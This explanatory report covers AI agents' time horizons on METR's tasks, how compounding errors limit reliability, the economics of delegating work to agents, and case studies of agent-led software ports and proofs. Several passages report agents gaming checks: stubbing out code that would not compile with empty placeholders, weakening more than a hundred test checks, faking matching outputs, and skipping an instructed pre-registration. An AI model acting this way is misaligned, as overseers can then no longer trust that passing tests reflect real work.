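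If every human time is twice as long as it should be, then every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. Only an error that varies with the length of the task can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. If so, their faster times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR's figures indicate.

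The critics are therefore right that nobody should read "12 hours" as 12 hours of their own work, but their objections to the baselines cast much less doubt on the estimated rate of growth.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

The larger problem is that progress on these tasks may not carry over to other work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from that work. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Payment software at a real shop differs on most of these points. For example, one wrong refund rule can cost the shop money before anyone notices.

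Automatic scoring also makes the agents look more capable than they are. METR reports that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A fix for the double charge might pass every test and still be so confusing that the next programmer has to rewrite it. METR's experiments with software developers working on real projects raise related doubts.

METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, but the horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For example, when the best software horizon was around 16 hours, leading agents still failed most of even the shortest computer-use tasks in OSWorld.

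The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly check an answer, as in coding and mathematics, so it isn't surprising that agents have improved less on tasks where nobody can do that quickly.

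METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes people about $2,500 worth of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to improve on an already highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. METR estimated that agents are a better investment than people only on small budgets, up to a limit that ranged from nothing to $3,300. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work.

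Data from inside the AI companies are the most direct evidence about ordinary work, at least in AI research. In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Naam combined the company's later figures with similar ones from Google and estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's chart to current models gives estimates 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

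The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because researchers often give unclear instructions and some of the tasks may be impossible. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for this, but nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and the task lengths are estimates. Still, people do give unclear instructions at work, and these problems are unlikely to explain the whole of a gap this large.

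If the gap stays constant at 33-fold, it amounts to only five doublings. That would delay year-long tasks by about 22 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one, so even the slower forecast would move from 2030 to early 2033. If the gap keeps widening, the delay could be much longer.

Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's data show faster growth at lower success rates. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without help. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that modest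 success rate, the length of task they could finish more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's slower trend.

Both findings can be right. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks while vague requests and faulty tools still ruin a fair number of short ones. In that case, people would keep giving agents longer tasks and checking the results, but agents' ability to finish tasks unchecked would lag far behind.

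### Will growth slow down?

One argument for a slowdown is that companies can't keep increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning so quickly. Reinforcement learning was at first a small part of the cost of training a model, so a company could use ten times as much of it without spending much more in total. Once it takes up half of the training budget, a similar increase requires a much larger budget. If the rapid increase in reinforcement learning explains the fast progress since 2024, the doubling time for task length should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

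It had not done so by November 2026, if the 3.6-month figure is right. This may be partly because AI is helping to develop AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a separate METR report, which found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

METR sees no sign of the horizon levelling off, but it could still do so, because the early part of a curve that later flattens looks like exponential growth. Small changes in the data also lead to very different estimates of where the ceiling would be. The computing argument, however, predicts slower growth rather than a ceiling. If the doubling time returned to seven months, agents would reach year-long software tasks about a year and a half later, in 2030 instead of late 2028.

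## How reliable must an agent be before it is worth using?

An agent with a 16-hour time horizon fails at about half of the 16-hour tasks it tries. Whether it is worth using depends on what a failure costs. If a person can quickly spot and discard a bad result, an agent that succeeds one time in four may already save money. If nobody checks the result and a mistake costs $50,000, the agent may have to succeed more than 98% of the time. Karpathy was thinking mainly of costly mistakes, which is one reason he predicted such a long wait.

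### The march of nines

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and told Patel that many of his intuitions came from those five years. A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986, yet almost 40 years later he considered self-driving "nowhere near done". He called the reason a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about as much work as the one before. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in five years.

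How reliable a product must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. Patel put the human standard for driving at one mistake every 400,000 miles. If each mile counts as a task, that is a success rate of 99.99975%. Karpathy argued that serious software is similar, because a single mistake can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He made an exception for much of "vibe coding", casual programming in which people accept an agent's code without reading it closely.

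Patel objected that self-driving engineers had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models really had, since they still made many mistakes. But he agreed that software should spread much faster than cars, because "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

The analogy is weakest where people can check or undo a mistake. Nobody can test a car's left turn in traffic and then reverse a crash, but a programmer can run the double-charge fix on a copy of the web shop, release it to a few customers and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Many failures then waste minutes rather than kill people. The analogy holds much better for actions nobody can undo, such as deleting customer records or publishing a secret key. These are rare in ordinary programming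 but common in running a payment system.

However, checking an agent's work takes time. Karpathy thinks driverless car companies that rely on remote helpers still have people involved, just out of sight. An agent also still depends on a person if a reviewer checks every result, so the reviewer's time should count in deciding whether the agent is worth using.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to fix the double charge, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore succeed at the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time, and it would need 99.99% per step to succeed 99% of the time.

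*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this pattern in 10,664 runs. Steady compounding described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The type of task affected the speed of the decline almost as much as the choice of model.

Steps are hard to count in real work, so Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used time instead. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute that a person would need for the task. This risk per minute is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life equals its 50% time horizon, T₅₀. The probability of success on a task of length t is

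S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's probability of success. An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks will therefore complete only a quarter of its two-day tasks.

The formula also gives the horizon at any success rate p as T₅₀ × log₂(1/p). An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a horizon of about 5 hours at 80%, 71 minutes at 95% and 14 minutes at 99%.

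For a task of fixed length, raising an agent's success rate from 90% to 99% requires a 50% horizon about ten and a half times as long, or 3.4 more doublings. That takes about 15 months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and 24 months if it doubles every seven. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes almost exactly as long, so Ord's model gives the same steady progress that Karpathy described, provided that horizons keep growing exponentially. The slower rate, about two years for each added nine, happens to match the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla.

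On this model, agents would gain five more nines of reliability in a decade at the slower rate and eight at the faster one. Few office tasks need that many. The march of nines supports a ten-year forecast for work that must be about as reliable as driving, but not for work in which a 1% failure rate is acceptable.

### Where the half-life model goes wrong

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. The model puts them at about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found them to be between a sixth and a quarter of it. Figures in METR's March note on its modelling assumptions (2026) imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Ord's model would predict 3.9 hours from its 50% horizon of 12 hours. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Ord's model predicts about 5 hours, but Naam gives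 a measured figure of four hours, and Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives just over three.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from the curve METR fits to its results. Agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve slope more gently along its whole length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by as much as 100%.

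Hazard rates may also change during a task. In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1, so that an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his original hypothesis was probably wrong.

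The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of curve. All three columns describe an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The middle column uses METR's type of curve with an 80% horizon of four hours, as in Naam's figure for Mythos Preview, and the last uses a κ of 0.6.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
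| 80% | 5.2 h | 4 h | 2.4 h |
| 90% | 2.4 h | 1.8 h | 42 min |
| 95% | 71 min | 51 min | 13 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 10 min | 50 seconds |

The horizon estimates differ by about a factor of two at 80% reliability, but by a factor of 17 at 99%. Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fit the available data about equally well. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

The falling hazard may be an artifact of averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of a company's tasks and 64 hours on the other half, with the same mix at every task length. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent succeeds at 73% of the four-hour tasks, and if the hazard were the same for all tasks, it would succeed at 28% of the 16-hour ones. It succeeds at 45% instead because it still completes most of the easy ones, so the averages alone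 would make the hazard seem to fall as the agent works.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used such runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, it seemed to rise, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. Results from the newer data were mixed, and the effect disappeared for tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. Zhao's test relies on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and a rising hazard could just mean that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

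### Recovery and retries

The compounding formula assumes that every mistake ruins the task. But if an agent makes mistakes in 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task. Over 100 steps, its success rate rises from 37% to 90%, the same gain as if it made mistakes in only 0.1% of steps and repaired none. Better recovery can therefore reduce how far the rate of mistakes must fall.

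People may already have this advantage. In METR's data, the human success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. If the risk of failure at each moment were constant, the rate would be 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from the formula), but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that averaging people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

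Retries can also raise reliability, and they take little effort if a program can tell a good result from a bad one. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. Retries help less on real tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at repeated runs by 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. They would expect only about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

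An agent that always succeeds at a third of tasks, always fails at another third and has an even chance on the rest will succeed 50% of the time on average. METR found roughly this pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon. Giving such an agent ten tries at each task raises the share it completes at least once to only 67%, because retries help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

A single reliability figure is less informative than it looks. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Zhao explains that the 80% horizon then changes by about a factor of ten, depending on whether it is calculated for a typical task or averaged over all tasks of that length.

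### Is the trend impressive only at low reliability?

Gary Marcus has objected that METR's trend looks impressive only because METR requires so little reliability. He is right about the horizons themselves. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of twelve hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%, and many employers would consider even 80% poor.

The objection is weaker against the rate of growth. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If higher success rates follow the same trend, a stricter standard delays each milestone by a fixed time. Under the half-life model, agents' 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after their 50% horizon does. That delay is 26 months if horizons double about every four months, and 43 months if they double about every seven.

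But the agreement between the two doubling times is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two horizons aren't fully independent estimates. In a January note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) says it reads both off the same two-parameter curve. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend, but it hasn't measured them.

METR has good reasons not to report a 99% horizon. The tasks would have to be very short, which would make it hard to design them and to measure how long people take. METR would also need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would have to estimate the agent's 99% horizon as zero.

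Nobody knows how quickly agents are approaching the reliability needed for some work that people won't check. METR says that if errors are critical and the result is hard to verify, a task is worth automating only when the success rate is at least 98%. Other tasks can require a far lower rate.

### When delegation pays

Suppose writing the double-charge fix by hand would take $800 worth of the programmer's time. An agent run costs $30, and checking the result takes $120 worth of time. If the agent's fix is wrong, the programmer discards it and writes one by hand.

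Let h be the cost of the person's work, a the cost of the agent run, c the cost of checking and p the probability that the agent succeeds. Under checked delegation, the shop always pays a + c, and it also pays h whenever the agent fails. Delegation is cheaper than doing the work by hand if

a + c + (1 − p)h < h, which means p > (a + c)/h

With these numbers, the threshold is 150/800, or 19%. An agent that fails three times out of four is still worth using.

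Now suppose the shop has no good tests, so the programmer has to trace every route a payment can take. If checking costs $640, the threshold rises to 84%. A cheaper agent would hardly help, since even a free one would have to succeed 80% of the time.

The programmer may also miss an error. Let m be the share of failures that slip through and L the loss from each. The condition becomes

a + c + (1 − p)((1 − m)h + mL) < h

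If the check misses 20% of failures and each missed failure costs $5,000 in refunds and lost customers, the threshold for the task with the $120 check rises from 19% to 60%. If the shop skips the check, every failure goes undetected, and the threshold depends mainly on the size of the loss.

| How the shop handles the agent's result | Loss from each missed error | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
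| $120 check that catches every failure | None | 19% |
| $640 check that catches every failure | None | 84% |
| $120 check that misses 20% of failures | $5,000 | 60% |
| $640 check that misses 20% of failures | $5,000 | 92% |
| No check | $5,000 | 85% |
| No check | $50,000 | 98.5% |

Without a check, the tolerable failure rate is (h − a)/L. If the loss grows tenfold, the agent can fail only a tenth as often, so it needs one more nine of reliability. This is the economic reason for Karpathy's "march of nines". A shop that limits the damage from a mistake, for instance by capping the refunds an agent may issue, needs fewer nines.

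The calculation so far assumes that the programmer never makes mistakes. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at even trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 times. If the programmer's own work goes wrong 1% of the time, the threshold for unchecked work with a $50,000 loss falls from 98.5% to 97.5%. With a $5 million loss, it falls from 99.98% to about 99%. When mistakes are very expensive, the agent needs to be only about as reliable as the person it replaces. A business with that much at stake would normally have someone check the programmer's work too, which raises the standard the agent has to meet.

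If an agent is reliable enough, checking its work can also cost more than it saves. When a bad fix costs the shop $5,000 and a $120 check misses 20% of failures, checking saves money only until the agent succeeds about 96% of the time. Above that, the shop would save money by skipping the check and accepting the occasional bad fix. When a bad fix costs $50,000, the check remains worthwhile until the success rate reaches 99.7%.

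Supervised use also lowers the threshold because a person can often repair a failed attempt. If the programmer can repair a bad fix for $400 instead of starting again for $800, delegation with the $120 check saves money even if the agent never gets everything right, because each fix would cost $550 in total. But METR warns that even if better agents need half as many interventions, they will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take more work.

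### One agent, two jobs

At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, $800 buys a little over five hours of work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 75% of tasks that long on METR's type of curve, and 79% on Ord's original model. At 75%, the agent would save the shop $450 per task if checking each fix cost $120 and the programmer caught every mistake. It would still save $240 if a fifth of the failures slipped through and cost $5,000 each. If checking cost $640, the shop would lose $70 per task even if the programmer caught every mistake. If the shop released the fixes unchecked and each failure cost $50,000, the average task would cost more than $12,000.

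Two programmers could use the same agent on tasks of the same length and disagree about whether it is worth using. A programmer who has thorough tests and can undo any change would find it valuable, while one working on unusual code that only a careful reader can judge, as Karpathy did on nanochat, would be better off without it.

The success rates in this example are probably too high for ordinary work. In OpenAI's data from October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. At that rate, the shop would save $130 on the task with the reliable $120 check. But if the reviewer missed a fifth of the failures, at $5,000 each, the shop would lose more than $400 per task. At that level of reliability, whether the agent is worth using depends on how well the reviewer catches its mistakes.

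## What do people who work with agents report, and do controlled studies agree?

The most impressive results people report with agents come from projects where a program did most of the checking of the agents' work. In 2026, one engineer supervised agents that translated a popular piece of software into another programming language in 11 days. Other agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also in 11 days. Controlled trials have found much less benefit. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR's follow-up with newer tools suggested a speedup, but METR couldn't measure it reliably.

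Users' reports and the controlled trials conflict less than they seem to, because the trials covered ordinary tasks on code the programmers already knew. But the trials also showed that people misjudge how much time AI saves them, so the most useful parts of a user's report are those that someone else can check.

### The Bun port

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how agents running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 ported all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun, which Sumner created, is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and Sumner was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them.

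He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he ran up to 64 agents at once. One agent wrote each piece of code. Two others looked for bugs, seeing only the change and with instructions to assume it was wrong. A fourth made the corrections.

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When they made mistakes, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. At first they kept interfering with each other's files. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, they replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. New instructions fixed both problems.

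Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. Sumner accepted the port once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none was being skipped. He also read a lot of the code, but reading all million new lines in 11 days would have meant reading more than 60 a minute, day and night.

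By July, users and developers had found 19 new bugs, all since fixed. One came from a kind of check that runs in every version of a Zig program but only in the debugging version of a Rust program. The released version therefore skipped a function call inside the check, which broke a feature that updates web pages during development. Still, Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

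The port as a whole meets the standard of checked delegation, with a person supervising. Many individual pieces came closer to unchecked completion, since only programs and other agents examined them. The port is not evidence that agents meet the employee standard, because Sumner chose the goal, designed the process and decided when the result was good enough.

The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes, that is roughly $900,000, so the attempt would have been worth making even with a one-in-four chance of success. But he also says the team would never have done the port by hand, so using AI didn't save $900,000. He isn't neutral, either, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Outsiders can inspect the code and run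 the tests, but nobody can check his estimate of three engineers for a year.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub rebuilt the scaffold behind its Copilot agents more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents the project as a rewrite that the company couldn't have afforded before agents. The agents produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks for roughly $120,000.

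GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents" with porting the Copilot runtime to Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub drove the port but teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team replaced the old code piece by piece, in 128 pull requests, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes.

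This is checked delegation too, though people read less of the code than the phrase suggests. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of Rust each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. GitHub sells the agent that did the work, so this estimate calls for the same caution as Sumner's.

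### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians have since tried to write the proof in a form that a computer can check. This is slow because they must spell out every step that a human reader would fill in. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort since 2024 that mathematicians expected to take years.

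Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to prioritize, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after Peng switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped to build. It maps which statements depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next without remembering the whole project. Better organization made up for some of the poor memory that also limits agents in ordinary jobs.

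Lean checked the finished proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. A separate program confirmed that the statement in the proof matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library, so the agents had not proved something easier. Anyone can therefore rely on the result without reading the 13 million lines. Of the three projects, this one comes closest to completion without human checking, though Anthropic's own staff and model carried it out.

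Buzzard told Anthropic that the proof was robust enough for others to build on. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also says that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, but a great deal about what computer-checked proof can now do. Wiles had already found the proof's argument, so the agents had an argument to follow, though they still had an enormous amount of work to do.

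The same is true of the two software ports, in which the old program defined what the new one should do. Julien Danjou, whose company Mergify is not an AI developer, had agents port one of its tools to Rust, a language he can't write. The port took more than forty pull requests. He too finds porting a program that already has tests easier than new work.

### When the tests mislead

Anthropic also had agents rewrite the interface through which customers' programs reach Claude. The agents wrote a first version of the core in about a week. menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* reports that by April the new code passed about 98% of the tests, but its results matched the old system's on only about a quarter of the real traffic that engineers compared. The agents had also translated the tests, weakening more than a hundred of the checks in the process.

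So the engineers stopped relying on the tests. Claude can answer the same question differently each time, so they ran the model once and fed its output through both the old and the new software. Any difference in the results had to come from the software. Agents proposed corrections and engineers reviewed them. *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions that an engineer rejected one correction because the agent had made the results match by simply copying a missing description into the files. Anthropic moved public traffic to the new system in September, months after the first week of coding.

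This account is more credible than most company success stories because it includes an embarrassing failure. It also helps explain why the Bun port went so quickly. Sumner's agents worked against tests that they had no need to rewrite, so they couldn't easily make a bad port pass by weakening the tests. Before a company relies on tests instead of a reviewer, it has to keep the agents from changing them.

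A good numerical target can help in the same way. During a two-week effort to speed up Anthropic's Claude website and desktop app, the agents worked best when they had a number to beat, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). Measured times varied too much from run to run, so the agents counted the processor's instructions instead. People approved all of the more than 3,000 changes, an average of over 200 a day. Anthropic says none caused an incident for customers, but at that pace the reviewers must have relied heavily on the measurements.

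Some programmers supervise agents much more closely. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used hundreds of small prompts to port parts of a JavaScript engine to Rust with Claude Code and Codex. The port came to about 25,000 lines, and its output was identical to the original's. It took two weeks, which was far slower than the Bun port, but the developer would have expected it to take several months by hand.

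### Work that no program can check

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026.

Mollick asked an agent to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this, so the agent studied the code of two apps that control the keyboard. It then wrote six games that worked on the first try. Mollick could judge the games by playing them.

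The business was harder to judge. Mollick asked for one that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The agent considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before launching it, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them good value. He thought a few hours of human work a week might make it viable. The trial therefore provides some evidence about how well the agent can plan a business, but very little about how well it can run one, which is what the employee standard applies to.

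For the research project, the agent had to find an open question in entrepreneurship and write a paper on it. It estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It was 182 pages long because the agent added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. The agent also failed to register its methods in advance as instructed, and wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

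Mollick had spent less than an hour on the paper, but nobody had fully checked it. The standard of checked delegation also counts the time needed for checking, and a specialist might need days to go through the 182 pages. Nobody should rely on the finding until that work is done.

A fourth trial shows a weakness in the agent's taste. Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It first built an accurate but joyless website, and then a childish game. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them on its own. Mollick is an enthusiast who had early access to the model and chose the tasks for these trials himself, and nobody did the same work without the model for comparison. The faults he reports are still informative, because automatic tests would miss most of them.

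### METR's trials

None of these reports compares the same kind of work with and without AI. METR made that comparison in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. According to Willison, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Dubach counts 246 tasks.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

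The trial tested supervised use in conditions that were hard for AI. The developers knew their code well, so they had less to gain from help. Platformer notes that they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5, a model that is now very old. The 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between felt and measured speed is a reason to distrust people's estimates of the time they save with newer models too.

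METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and many now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
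| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR warns against taking the new estimates at face value, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way.

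Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take four hours each by hand and 5% less with an agent. The other two take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours each with an agent. The agent would cut the total from 72 hours to about 34, or by 52%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers found it hard to report their hours because they did something else while an agent was running. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

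### Faster work and more valuable work

The 52% saving in the example could be misleading too. If the programmer would never have spent 20 hours on either of the long tasks without an agent, the agent produced two extra pieces of work rather than saving 36 hours, and that extra work may not be worth much.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive data display, which would have taken far longer by hand but may hardly matter to the project.

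Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found published work from only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

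METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of agents' work for seven of its technical staff in January. On tasks done with Claude Code, the estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The author regards these figures as a rough upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. A person can save a lot of time on tasks that suit an agent and still spend most of the week on other work.

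### The quality of the delivered software

Time per task also doesn't measure what happens after an agent finishes. Microsoft used GitHub's Copilot coding agent for ten months on the code underlying .NET, its software development platform. The agent opened 878 pull requests, according to a summary on daily.dev, and maintainers accepted 535 of them. Microsoft reports a success rate of 67.9%, which apparently excludes requests still awaiting a decision.

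The agent succeeded most often at removing and tidying up code (84.7%) and least often at making code faster (54.5%). Proper instructions for setting up its working environment raised the overall success rate from 41.7% to about 71%. Someone who tried the agent without those instructions could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

Microsoft puts the success rate for its own employees at 87.1%, but cautions against comparing this with the agent's rate. People chose which tasks to give the agent, and an employee who has spent days on a change has usually dropped the bad ideas before submitting it. The figures do show that delegating work to the agent was workable on large and important software when people reviewed the results, about a third of which they rejected. Reviewing then became the bottleneck. About two thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, and if an agent writes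 a test to match faulty code, the test will pass and make the fault harder to find or fix.

In broader data, some of the extra code appears to cause trouble later. O'Reilly cites an analysis of 28 million automated runs at CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software for other companies. Programmers were more active, but less of their work reached the main version of the code and a smaller share of builds succeeded. Dubach reports that DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, has linked AI use to both more delivered software and more instability. The two sets of findings differ on whether more work gets finished, but both include signs of lower reliability. Neither is enough to show that AI was the cause, since teams that adopt it early may differ in other ways.

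There is much less evidence about maintenance over several years. Sumner says Bun's new code feels very similar to the old code, which should help his team maintain it, but the port was less than two months old when he wrote that.

### Why reports and trials can both mislead

Successful projects are much more likely to become public than failed ones. If ten companies try to port their software with agents and three succeed, readers will probably hear about the three. The published cases are therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but they don't reliably show how often agents succeed. The companies behind the best-known cases also sell the agents, which gives them a reason to choose flattering examples and high estimates of how long the work would have taken people.

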